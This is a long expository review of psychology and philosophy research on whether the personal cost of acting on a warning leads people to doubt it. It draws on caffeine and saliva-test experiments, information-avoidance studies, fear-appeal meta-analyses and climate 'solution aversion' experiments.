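People may not distinguish between judging how probable a hypothesis is and deciding whether to accept it. In the model Rigoli (2026) presents in *Bayes or Pascal?*, people unconsciously work out the probability of each hypothesis and then adopt the one with the highest expected value. Suppose the evidence makes drastic climate change 70% likely. Believing in it is worth 2 to a man whether or not it is true, while believing it is a hoax is worth 8 to him if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. Believing in the hoax has an expected value of 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, which is more than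 2, so he sincerely believes in it. His confidence also depends on the gap between the two expected values, so asking how sure he is wouldn't reveal the 70%. His reasoning is close to what Rudner recommends for deciding what to accept, but he mistakes the result for a judgment about the facts. Rigoli offers this as a theory of how motivated reasoning could work and does not try to settle how common it is.

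### Whether stakes can change what a person knows

Jeffrey's reply assumes that probability can be judged without considering cost. In *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, Kim (2017) describes a broader view as orthodox, that practical concerns don't affect whether a belief is justified, and adds that many philosophers have recently abandoned it. Their alternative, pragmatic encroachment, holds that whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge depends partly on practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong.

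Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* explains the standard example. Hannah is deciding whether to avoid a long queue at her bank on Friday by coming back the next day, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She seems to know that it will be open if little depends on it, but not if missing a deadline would be a disaster, even though her memory is exactly the same in both cases. One argument that the stakes really do affect whether she knows starts from the idea that people are entitled to rely on what they know. If they can know something without being completely certain of it, some stakes will be so high that relying on it would be reckless. The argument concludes that, at those stakes, they no longer know it.

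This would help Owen less than he might hope. He could say that he doesn't know his lungs are in danger, but he would find it at least as hard to claim that he knows they are fine, since being wrong about that could kill him. In Mark Schroeder's version, which Gao also describes, the bad consequences of error are reasons to withhold judgment, not to believe the opposite.

A few philosophers also let practical concerns affect probabilities. Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic argue that such concerns can help settle a person's starting probability when no specific information is available. The usual objection is that changing a probability without new evidence exposes people to a guaranteed loss. Suppose Owen thinks there is a 30% chance that a scan will find damage, and pays £30 for a ticket worth £100 if it does. He then learns that he can't take the pill, which has no bearing on what the scan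 will find, but he lowers his estimate to 20% and sells the ticket for £20. He is £10 worse off whatever the scan finds. Gao has suggested that some sensitivity to practical concerns could still be reasonable for people with limited time and attention, but it is hard to defend Owen's change to an estimate he had already based on good evidence. Letting practical concerns affect probabilities is easier to defend for unprecedented events, where there is little evidence to fix a starting point.

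### Different starting points and different sources

People can also disagree about the probability itself for reasons unrelated to cost. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that people will respond to new information in similar ways whether they hold a belief because it is pleasant or because of earlier evidence. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar point about climate change in a 2019 review, arguing that the evidence could equally come from people who resist unwelcome conclusions or from people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

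Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised two standard experiments because people's prior beliefs could explain the results without bias. In one, researchers describe a study's methods identically to everyone but vary its conclusion. In the other, they keep the information the same but vary which party endorses it. People may think less of a study with an unwelcome conclusion without being biased, because changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what they already believed, and a poor fit can be a good reason to doubt the study.

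Readers' prior beliefs can greatly change how much they should trust a source, even if they don't want any particular answer. Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a laboratory is competent and right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is useless and right only half the time. The laboratory then reports that a chemical is dangerous. A reader who already thought there was a 95% chance of danger should now be 63% confident that the laboratory is competent, while one who thought there was a 5% chance should be only 22% confident. Anyone would likewise distrust a thermometer that showed 40°C in a snowstorm. Differences in prior belief also affect experiments on climate change that compare how liberals and conservatives respond to the same text.

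Some experimenters rule out differences in starting beliefs as an explanation by using messages that have a correct interpretation. In an experiment by Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, people gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher or lower, from a source that might be unreliable. Since both answers had seemed equally likely, the message gave no clue to whether the source was reliable. People still trusted the source more when its message pointed towards the answer they preferred. Differences in starting beliefs therefore can't explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning.

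Little and Nunnari used a different method, based on the principle that the order in which a rational person learns things should not affect their final beliefs. Their participants considered real US ballot propositions. In the first study, participants learned which party tended to support a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced how they would vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but it had no more influence when it came first.

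In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour ended up about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a case to make apparently changed how people took in the information, whereas knowing their party's view did not.

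### Suspicion of the messenger

People can also use a proposed remedy to learn about whoever proposes it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real. He believes that experts would warn him 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so a warning should raise his estimate to 69%. Then the experts add that the only solution is a tax they have wanted for years. He concludes that they would have issued the warning 60% of the time even if there were no hazard, so the warning should raise his estimate only to 27%.

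A person may stop believing a warning when he hears that the proposed remedy is a tax, as solution aversion would predict, even if he doesn't expect to pay the tax. He may suspect that whoever proposed the tax has an interest in it, though that suspicion could be unfair. *Climate change denial and beliefs about science* (Kovaka, 2019) describes how organised opponents of climate science try to make the public doubt the scientists' credibility. People who have absorbed that message may discount a warning without thinking about what acting on it would cost them. An experimenter could test whether distrust explains the disbelief by having someone with no interest in the remedy propose it.

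Kovaka also suggests a simpler reason for doubt, that many people misunderstand science. Some Americans think of themselves as pro-science and know that most climate scientists accept human-caused warming, but reject it anyway. One writer Kovaka quotes accepts that most scientists probably believe in human-caused warming, but argues that a vocal minority shows the science is far from settled. This argument could persuade someone who expects good science to produce near-unanimous agreement. Kovaka thinks such misconceptions combine with partisan bias to produce denial, but says this idea still needs to be tested directly.

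### Loyalty to a group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed that people assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with others who matter to them. He called this identity-protective cognition. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, he doubts that many people define themselves by their ideology, and he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups they belong to. His theory holds that members of different groups not only start from different beliefs but also give different weight to new evidence because of their group ties.

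On this account, believing in climate change can put a person at odds with friends and neighbours. This conflict would arise even if the remedy were free, so it isn't an implied cost.

Kahan also asked Americans what climate scientists believe, rather than what is true. Kovaka reports that a conservative Republican had a nearly 75% chance of knowing that scientists expect global warming to flood many coastal regions, compared with more than 85% for a liberal Democrat. People on both sides tended to overestimate how alarmed scientists are, and only 31% knew that scientists do not expect warming to increase skin cancer. Kahan concluded that people who tell pollsters they reject climate change are often declaring their allegiance. Kovaka objects that if saying the climate is changing is disloyal, believing it presumably is too.

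Recent experiments give Kahan's theory less support than its popularity might suggest. One version holds that clever people are especially good at defending their group's position. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's revised political beliefs with those that unbiased reasoning would have produced. They found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and consistent evidence that analytic thinkers' beliefs were closer to the unbiased ones. Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments for *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*. They found that information about a policy made people rely less on their party's position, while thinking harder did not. This suggests that people follow their party partly because they lack other information, which need not involve a wish to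 be loyal.

### Denying a risk while believing in it

Some people who publicly deny a risk may privately believe in it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined every available projection documented by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists between 1977 and 2003. Most accurately forecast the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as projections from universities and governments. The company's scientists also correctly dismissed the prospect of a coming ice age. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties in public and pretending not to know when human-caused warming would become measurable.

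Exxon's scientists produced accurate climate forecasts, although few organisations had more to lose from action on climate change. If managers understood those forecasts and told the public otherwise, their denial was strategic, and biased belief is not needed to explain it. However, the forecasts only show what the scientists had worked out. Managers could have read them and sincerely thought them too uncertain to act on.

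Strategic denial can also create sincere doubt. Members of the public who hear a company dispute the science may believe the company even if they have nothing to lose themselves. The people who argue the company's case may also come to believe it, as Little and Nunnari's participants did after arguing for assigned positions.

### What a study must measure

A researcher who wants to show that implied cost affects belief has to measure several things besides belief.

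| Rival explanation | What to measure or vary |
|---|---|
| Acting isn't worth the cost | Probability, cost, loss and efficacy, each as the person sees it |
| The person demands more evidence before accepting the risk | A numerical probability as well as a yes or no |
| Different starting beliefs or trust | Probability before the evidence, and how likely the source would be to give the same warning if there were no hazard |
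| Suspicion of the messenger | Trust before and after people hear the remedy, including among people who would pay nothing |
| Group loyalty | The group's position, varied separately from the personal cost |
| Strategic denial | Private answers, and choices with the person's own money |

Little and Nunnari's method would also work for implied cost. Everyone would read the same evidence about a hazard and learn that the remedy was expensive, half of them before reading the evidence and half after. Both groups would finish with the same information, so prior beliefs and suspicion of the messenger should affect them equally. If the people who learned the price first gave the hazard a lower probability, the price had probably changed how they took in the evidence. People tend to remember best whatever comes first or last, so two more groups would need to learn about a cheap remedy, one before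 the evidence and one after.

The method would miss people who read the evidence fairly but talked themselves out of it after seeing the price. They would estimate the risk as lower when the remedy was expensive than when it was cheap, even if they learned the price last. Suspicion of the messenger could produce the same pattern, so the researcher would still have to ask about trust.

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that a convincing test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly for party loyalty. Personal cost should be easier to manipulate, because an experimenter can randomly assign people a small sacrifice but not a party loyalty.

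## Laboratory experiments on personal threats

Most laboratory research on unwelcome warnings concerns health. An experimenter can convince a student that a habit or an enzyme might harm her, then admit the deception before she goes home. Usually, these experiments compare people to whom the danger applies with people to whom it doesn't. Only a few vary how much a person would have to do about the danger, which is necessary to test whether people resist a warning more when acting on it would demand more of them.

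### Coffee drinkers and caffeine

In the 1987 experiments that Kunda (1990) summarised, women read an article linking caffeine to breast cancer and to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted this article, but they found a milder version as convincing as other women did. The milder version described fibrocystic disease as a common condition that some doctors did not regard as a disease.

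In *Defensive Processing of Personally Relevant Health Messages*, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1992) studied how coffee drinkers resist an article about a link between caffeine and a health risk. Women read one of two versions, in which most of the research either supported the link or went against it. Coffee drinkers believed in the link less than other women did, whichever version they read. Women who did not drink coffee found about as many weaknesses in the research on each side, while coffee drinkers found more in the research that supported the link. This suggests that coffee drinkers read attentively rather than skimming, but held the research supporting the link to a higher standard.

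The women in these experiments had chosen how much coffee to drink, so the groups may have differed in other ways, including what they already believed about caffeine. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) dealt with part of this problem in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self*. They gave a caffeine article to 60 women at Stanford University, 28 of whom drank coffee. After reading it, half the women filled in a questionnaire about the value that mattered most to them, such as religion or politics, and the others about the value that mattered least. Among women asked about their least important value, coffee drinkers accepted the article less than non-drinkers did. Coffee drinkers asked about their most important value accepted it and said they intended to cut down.

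The researchers assigned the questionnaires at random, so prior beliefs can't explain the difference between the two groups of coffee drinkers. The women filled out the questionnaire after reading the article, so it must have affected how they judged the article or what they were willing to admit, not how they read it. The questionnaire didn't make coffee easier to give up or breast cancer less dangerous, so the coffee drinkers may have resisted the article partly because it made them look careless with their health. But with only about fifteen women in each of the four groups, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

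An experiment by Sherman and Kunda (1989) is more direct evidence against the explanation that people doubt a health threat because acting on it would be hard. They told some readers that caffeine made a serious disease worse and others that it slowed the disease down. When the article said caffeine was protective, the people who doubted it were those who consumed little caffeine. They had no habit to give up, and most of them could easily have drunk more coffee. Apparently the wish not to be in danger was enough to bias them. The heavy drinkers in the other experiments may also have been biased by not wanting to give up coffee. To find out, a researcher would have to vary how hard it was to give up, perhaps by telling half of them that switching to decaffeinated coffee would remove the risk.

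### Unwelcome test results

Other researchers randomly assigned which participants were told they were at risk. Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle (1986) gave students a sham saliva test for a deficiency of TAA, a fictitious enzyme. Students told they had the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than students told they did not.

Kunda points out that students could doubt a bad test result more than a good one without any wishful thinking, because they tend to assume that they are healthier than average. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that she has a deficiency, and that the test for it is right 90% of the time. After a bad result, she should put the chance at only 32%, so she is right to suspect a mistake. After a good result, she should be more than 99% sure that she is healthy.

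In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had participants put saliva on a strip of paper and decide for themselves when the test had finished. The strip never changed colour. Some participants had been told that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had a deficiency. The second group examined the strip for longer and retested themselves more often. In another of their experiments, participants turned over cards to learn about a student. According to Decision Science News, people who disliked him stopped after a few cards, whereas people who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice.

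Ditto and Lopez concluded that people think harder about unwelcome news. This is a milder fault than believing whatever one likes, and it is sensible in some ways, since bad news more often calls for a response, but it can still lead to false conclusions. Suppose a test is wrong 10% of the time, and someone accepts a good result but repeats the test after a bad one and believes the second result. If she is healthy, retesting lowers her chance of a false alarm from 10% to 1%. If she is ill, it raises her chance of wrongly concluding that she is healthy from 10% to 19%, even though she doesn't misread any result.

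People may scrutinize bad health results more because they are surprising than because they are unwelcome. Renner (2004) found that people also thought more about unexpectedly good results and considered them less accurate. A student who expects to be healthy will find a bad result both unwelcome and surprising, so the saliva experiments can't easily separate the two effects.

People can react this way even when a threat doesn't call for a burdensome remedy. In an experiment by Wyer and Frey (1983), students who were told they had done badly on an intelligence test became more sceptical of such tests, although the news didn't oblige them to do anything. An emotional person can do little about a warning that emotional people die young, but participants in a study by Greenberg and colleagues (1993) described themselves as less emotional after hearing this than after hearing that emotional people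 live long.

People also play down real medical results. Croyle, Sun and Hart (1997) asked people to recall their cholesterol test results. Those whose results put them at greatest risk were more likely to remember a healthier number than the one they had received. High cholesterol may mean giving up favourite foods or taking medication for years, so the prospect of these burdens could have contributed to the error, but so could fear of heart disease.

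In a later saliva experiment, Ditto, Jemmott and Darley (1988) told some participants that the deficiency they were being tested for was treatable. Participants with a bad result played it down less if they knew about the treatment. This fits the claim that people play down risks that would be hard to act on, since an easy treatment makes acting less difficult. But a treatable disease is also less frightening, so these participants may have played the result down less because they were less afraid.

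### Refusing to learn one's risk

In a nationally representative survey of 3,630 people, 39% said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. Some people who avoid medical tests say they worry about what they would have to do after a bad result. South African sex workers told researchers that they avoided HIV tests because a positive result would mean giving up a source of income. Among Nigerian women who had not seen a doctor about a suspicious breast lump, the most common reason was fear of needing a mastectomy.

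Howell and Shepperd cite these surveys in *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, but they did not want to rely on people's accounts of their own motives. They therefore ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned how burdensome a bad result would be. A researcher in medical scrubs told students that the university hospital was assessing their risk of a newly discovered disease. The students watched a video about it, answered questions for an online risk calculator and then chose whether to see their result. The disease was again TAA deficiency, and only four participants across the three experiments doubted the story.

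In the first experiment, the video described a disease with symptoms like those of endometriosis, including pain and infertility, without comparing it to anything the students knew. Half the students learned from the video that a definitive diagnosis required a cheek swab, and the other half that it required a cervical examination. In the second, everyone would need only a swab. Half the students learned that treatment meant taking pills for an unspecified period, and the rest heard nothing about treatment. The third experiment included men, used a disease with symptoms like those of type 2 diabetes, and varied whether treatment meant taking pills for two weeks or for life.

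| Participants | Lighter requirement | Refused to see result | Heavier requirement | Refused to see result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 women | Cheek swab | 45% | Cervical examination | 66% |
| 82 women | No treatment mentioned | 43% | Pills for an unspecified period | 67% |
| 66 women and men | Pills for two weeks | 21% | Pills for life | 52% |

The heavier requirement increased refusals substantially in every experiment. If the groups in each experiment were of equal size, the average increase was about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The true effect could well be smaller. Even if it were 25 points, experiments of these sizes would all reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time, so the researchers were probably somewhat lucky. Still, three different burdens produced the same pattern, and a flaw in one comparison does not carry over to the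 others. For example, a cervical examination is unpleasant for reasons unrelated to obligation, but this is not a problem for the comparison involving a course of pills.

Howell and Shepperd also asked the students how serious the disease was and how worried they were about developing it. Students facing heavier requirements gave much the same answers as the others, and neither answer predicted who refused. This makes it less likely that a harder treatment had simply made the disease sound more frightening. The burden of treatment also had no detectable effect on how serious students thought the disease was, the only belief about the hazard that the researchers measured. If people deny risks that would be burdensome to act on, students facing a lifetime of pills should have considered the disease less serious than students facing two weeks of them.

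But the experiments are a weak test of that prediction. The students answered these questions after choosing, when those who had refused to look had no bad news to explain away. They also never estimated how likely they were to have the disease. Howell and Shepperd therefore provide good evidence that a burden makes people avoid information, but almost none about whether it changes what they believe.

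It is also unclear whether the students who refused were being unreasonable. They had read that if they saw their result and it showed a high risk, state law would require them to have the definitive test within two weeks. People can normally learn a worrying fact without having to act on it, but a student who wanted her own doctor to carry out any cervical examination could keep that choice only by refusing to see her result. This objection is strongest for the first experiment. In the other two, the compulsory test was a cheek swab for everyone, and only the treatment differed. A student could presumably have learned her risk, had the swab and refused the pills, although she may not have thought she could.

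Even without the legal threat, a harder treatment makes a diagnosis less useful. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that the calculator will put her at high risk, in which case treatment would bring her a benefit of 50. If the treatment is two weeks of pills, a burden of 10, learning her result is worth 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8. If it is a lifetime of pills, a burden of 45, learning her result is worth 0.2 × (50 − 45) = 1. If looking also makes her uneasy, a burden of 3, she should look in the first case and refuse in the second, even though her estimate of the risk is 20% in both.

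Some later evidence suggests that people do not always weigh their reasons carefully before refusing to learn their risk. In *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation*, people were more willing to learn their risk of diabetes after completing a questionnaire about their motives, and more willing to learn their risk of cardiovascular disease after listing and rating their reasons for and against learning it. If they had already weighed those reasons, a reminder should have made little difference, though the questionnaires may also have led people to think that learning their risk was the responsible choice. In *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, Howell and Shepperd found that affirming people's self-worth eliminated the extra refusals that an unwelcome obligation usually causes. The affirmation made the obligation no less burdensome, so something other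 than a calculation of costs and benefits probably contributed to those refusals.

A feeling of obligation also matters in research by Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen, which Chicago Booth Review (2021) describes. They asked people to choose between gift cards for two restaurants, only one of which listed calories on its menu. When the menus were otherwise comparable, 33% chose the restaurant that left the calories out. The share was 44% when the menus also included ratings of service and atmosphere, which gave people another reason to offer for their choice. This excuse made almost no difference to people who imagined going out for their own birthday, presumably because they felt free to eat what they liked. This fits the idea that people need to avoid or deny a truth only if they think knowing it would commit them to something. The effect of the excuse also suggests that experiments with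 an openly offered choice, like Howell and Shepperd's, underestimate how often people avoid information in ordinary life, where excuses are plentiful.

People who would rather avoid a health result may disbelieve it when they can't avoid it. In a series of studies reported in *Information Avoidance*, Meese (2022) found that people who prefer not to receive health information also think less of it when they get it. In one experiment, Meese gave everyone identical feedback from a fictitious COVID-19 risk test, which ruled out the explanation that these people tend to get worse results. Meese concludes that people substitute one form of self-protection for another. If so, many of the students who refused to see their result would have disputed a bad one. Howell and Shepperd could have tested this by giving all the students a high-risk result and asking how far they believed it.

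### Parents who planned to use day care

Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in a short article also called *Wishful Thinking*, came closer to measuring how a conclusion that would be hard to act on affects belief. They recruited people who expected to have children and who thought that home care was better for a child than day care. Some planned to look after their children at home, while others planned to use day care despite this belief. Everyone read about two studies with different methods. One study favoured home care and the other favoured day care, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

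Participants who planned to use day care rated the study that favoured it as more convincing, whichever method it had used, and afterwards they were much less sure that home care was better. Those who planned to stay at home preferred the study that favoured home care. Prior beliefs and wishes usually predict the same judgement, but for the day-care group they predicted opposite ones, and the group's judgements matched its wishes.

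If day care harms children, parents who planned to use it would have to give up work and income or live with the guilt. But the researchers could not assign people's plans at random, so those who intended to use day care may have held their original belief less firmly or known more families who were happy with it. It is also unclear whether they wanted to avoid giving up work or only to think of themselves as good parents.

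### Shocks, cards and money

Sometimes wishes affect beliefs even when no action is possible. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 participants in total. Participants identified types of visual patterns, knowing that some types could be followed by an electric shock or a loss of money. They earned more for correct answers, and their answers did not affect whether the shock came. Even so, they were worse at identifying the patterns that meant danger.

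In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, the bias was greater when the patterns were harder to make out. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced it only when people could resolve the uncertainty by trying harder. Kunda had suggested that a strong reason to be accurate might increase bias, because people who think harder can also find better arguments for what they want to believe, but noted in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this. Engelmann and colleagues did not find that larger rewards increased bias.

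The participants didn't have to give anything up or take any action, so dread alone must have biased their reasoning. The experiments therefore strongly support the economists' theory that people adjust their beliefs to reduce anxiety, but they provide no evidence that cost has a separate effect.

Some earlier researchers had much more trouble finding wishful thinking. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reported a series of experiments in which people gave much the same probability to an outcome whether or not they wanted it to happen. Yet the effect had seemed easy to produce in older experiments. Marks (1951) asked children who knew how many picture cards were in a pack to guess whether they would draw one. More of them said yes when pictures won them a point than when pictures lost them one.

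*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl (2007) that statistically combined many studies, explained much of the disagreement. Desirability had a strong effect when people predicted which card would come up, but there was little sign of an effect when they estimated how likely a card was to come up. Someone who thinks the odds are even loses nothing by guessing the outcome she hopes for, so a hopeful guess need not come from a distorted estimate.

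The shock experiments are harder to explain as tie-breaking. If people merely broke ties in favour of the answer they preferred, they should also have done so when a pattern could win them money, but Engelmann and colleagues found no bias in that case. Wishful thinking may therefore depend on a threat, and many of the older experiments offered only small prizes. The patterns were also ambiguous, whereas the children had an exact count of the cards.

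A wish can also affect how people interpret a probability. In an experiment by Arrowood and Ross (1966), which Kunda discusses, participants might have to take a test. Those who expected to prepare a lot rated their own chance of taking it higher, on a six-point scale, than those who expected to prepare little. But the percentages the two groups gave for people in their position did not differ. Similarly, a baker who accepts that he has a 30% chance of lung disease may call that "unlikely" if he doesn't want to leave the bakery. A survey that asks only for words, or only for percentages, could miss this effect.

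Arrowood and Ross's result also counts against the claim that people doubt a risk when accepting it would require a sacrifice. People who faced more work to prepare for an event were more inclined to believe it would happen, perhaps because the work would otherwise be wasted. Yaryan and Festinger had found the same pattern in 1961. If this applies to hazards, the prospect of a sacrifice might make people doubt a danger only while they are still deciding whether to make the sacrifice. Someone who has already left a career over a risk, or committed to leaving, has a motive to believe the risk is real.

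### Fear and efficacy

Psychologists have worried since the 1950s that frightening people makes them stop listening. Janis and Feshbach (1953) gave people one of several talks on tooth decay and found that the most alarming talk changed their behaviour least. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is the best-known attempt to explain when alarming messages fail.

According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems large, they become frightened and consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger, for instance by booking a test. The rest try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulative.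 A more alarming message should therefore help when perceived efficacy is high and backfire when it is low.

Cost has no clear place in this model. Owen, the baker with damaged lungs, knows that leaving the bakery would protect him, and nothing prevents him from resigning, so his efficacy is high on both counts and the model predicts that he will act. In practice, a ruinous action may feel impossible, so when researchers ask people whether they "could" do something, the answers probably reflect some of its cost. Ronald Rogers's earlier protection motivation theory is more useful here because its 1983 version treats the costs of the recommended action as a separate influence that makes people less willing to take it.

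Witte and Mike Allen tested the model in a 2000 meta-analysis, with mixed results. Stronger fear appeals produced more defensive reactions, and so did weaker messages about efficacy. Messages high in both threat and efficacy changed people's minds and behaviour the most, but this would also happen if threat and efficacy each helped independently. The model's distinctive prediction is that the effect of threat depends on efficacy, and Witte and Allen did not find a significant interaction between the two.

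Witte's model predicts that a greater threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, thought that most studies were unsuitable for testing this, and kept only those that had varied both threat and efficacy and had recorded what people did. The results of the remaining studies matched the prediction, but there were so few studies that a couple of unusual results could have influenced the conclusion.

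The largest of these reviews, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, but those without one still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

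This counts against the strong version of Witte's model, in which a frightening message without a remedy does harm. It counts less strongly against the claim about implied cost. An average can rise even if a minority becomes defensive, and a warning can persuade Owen less than his colleague Marta, who needs only a pill, and still persuade both. Moreover, the outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which can all change even if people's estimates of how likely the harm is stay the same.

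Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective when they recommended doing something once, such as having a screening test, than when they recommended doing something repeatedly. Perhaps people find a warning harder to believe when it would commit them to years of effort. But even people who fully believe a warning are more likely to keep one appointment than to stay on a diet for life, so disbelief may not explain the difference.

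## Experiments on climate change

The students in the saliva experiments first heard of TAA deficiency from the researchers who tested them for it. By contrast, almost everyone who joins an experiment on climate change already has an opinion about it, and in the United States those opinions tend to differ by party. Researchers therefore keep the hazard the same and vary other things, such as the proposed remedy, the wording of the warning, or the money a person can make by ignoring it.

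### Regulation or the free market

Campbell and Kay, who introduced the term "solution aversion", wanted to explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that Republicans objected less to the idea of a warmer planet than to the regulation usually proposed in response. Their 2014 paper contains one correlational study and three experiments. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reports that Campbell and Kay attributed part of Republicans' doubt to a belief that climate remedies would hurt the American economy. A correlation between that belief and doubt is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks global warming is imaginary will also think that money spent on it is wasted.

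In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy. Some read about regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a policy that relied on the free market, for instance through green technology. Duke University reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats believed the forecast to the same extent whichever policy they read about.

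A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for the effect of a short text about policy, but the experiment had fewer than 200 participants, including Democrats. If 60 of the participants were Republicans and half of them read about each policy, the margin of error would be about 23 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Campbell and Kay acknowledged that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

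The Democrats' answers are evidence against explaining the gap by personal sacrifice. Nobody in the experiment had to pay for anything, but a carbon tax would make petrol more expensive for drivers of both parties. If people doubted the forecast because they didn't want to pay, Democrats should have doubted it more when the remedy was a tax. Perhaps they were too sure of the science for a policy to affect their answers, but it seems more likely that the Republicans disliked regulation on principle or distrusted scientists who appeared to be promoting it.

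In another of the experiments, which was about crime, people on the left were the ones who doubted the problem. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. This makes it hard to argue that solution aversion is peculiar to conservatives or to climate change. Their aversion is again a matter of principle, since a supporter of gun control loses little personally when a neighbour buys a gun.

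Comparing two remedies also does not show which one changed people's minds. Regulation may have made Republicans doubt the forecast, or the free market may have made them readier to believe it. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, argue that both happen. In four experiments, they took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ and paired them with remedies that suited one side. The two sides then disagreed about how serious the issues were. People played down a problem when its remedy conflicted with their politics and exaggerated it when the remedy fitted. Kafka and colleagues call this exaggeration solution attraction.

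However, the four experiments measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it should get. A sensible person might give low priority to a problem whose only available remedy would do harm, without doubting that the problem exists. Campbell and Kay's question about temperature was a better test of belief. In one experiment, Kafka and colleagues also found that the effect was partly due to people's belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense. That belief has more to do with political rivalry than with sacrifice.

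### A technical fix

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the Earth's environment on a large scale to offset some of the harm from climate change, for example by injecting particles into the stratosphere. It might appeal to people who dislike limits on industry. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested whether hearing about it would make people more open to climate science. They recruited about 1,500 people each in the United States and England. They later published the experiment as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015).

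Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, a body of scientists demanded a stricter ceiling on carbon dioxide. In another, the same body called for more investment in geoengineering, which it described as more effective than stricter limits. The third, given to a control group, was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same alarming article, which the researchers had assembled from real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, that the planned limits would therefore not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts, and that the risks would last well over a thousand years.

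People who value hierarchy and individual freedom usually doubt research on climate change more than people who value equality and community. In one experiment, the two groups disagreed less about whether an article on climate change was sound if they had first read about geoengineering. People who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, although some experts had worried that the prospect of a technical fix would make the public complacent.

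The small change in average concern fits the prediction made by Kahan and colleagues better than the claim that people disbelieve in climate change because acting on it would require personal sacrifice. Geoengineering would let egalitarians as well as individualists keep their cars, so if sacrifice were the reason for disbelief, people of every outlook should have become readier to believe the article. Kahan and colleagues had instead predicted that people with opposing values would respond in opposite ways and that the average would barely change. They reasoned that demands for stricter limits sound like an indictment of commerce and industry, while geoengineering makes climate change a problem for technology to solve.

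The news stories also differed in how effective they made the remedy sound. Scientists described geoengineering as the more effective remedy, so readers of that story had more reason for hope as well as less to give up. Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objected that the experiment started from a wrong premise about geoengineering. If that premise was wrong, the error matters more to campaigners than to psychologists, because participants reacted to the remedy as the story described it, whether or not it would work.

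### Fear of climate policy

Conservatives might doubt climate change because they fear what governments would do about it. In *Mitigation system threat partially mediates the effects of right-wing ideologies*, Clarke, Ling and colleagues (2019) called this fear "mitigation threat", meaning the perception that climate policies endanger the existing social and economic order. They found that people with right-wing attitudes were more likely to deny climate change. Mitigation threat statistically accounted for part of this link, since ideology predicted denial less strongly among people who felt equally threatened by climate policy.

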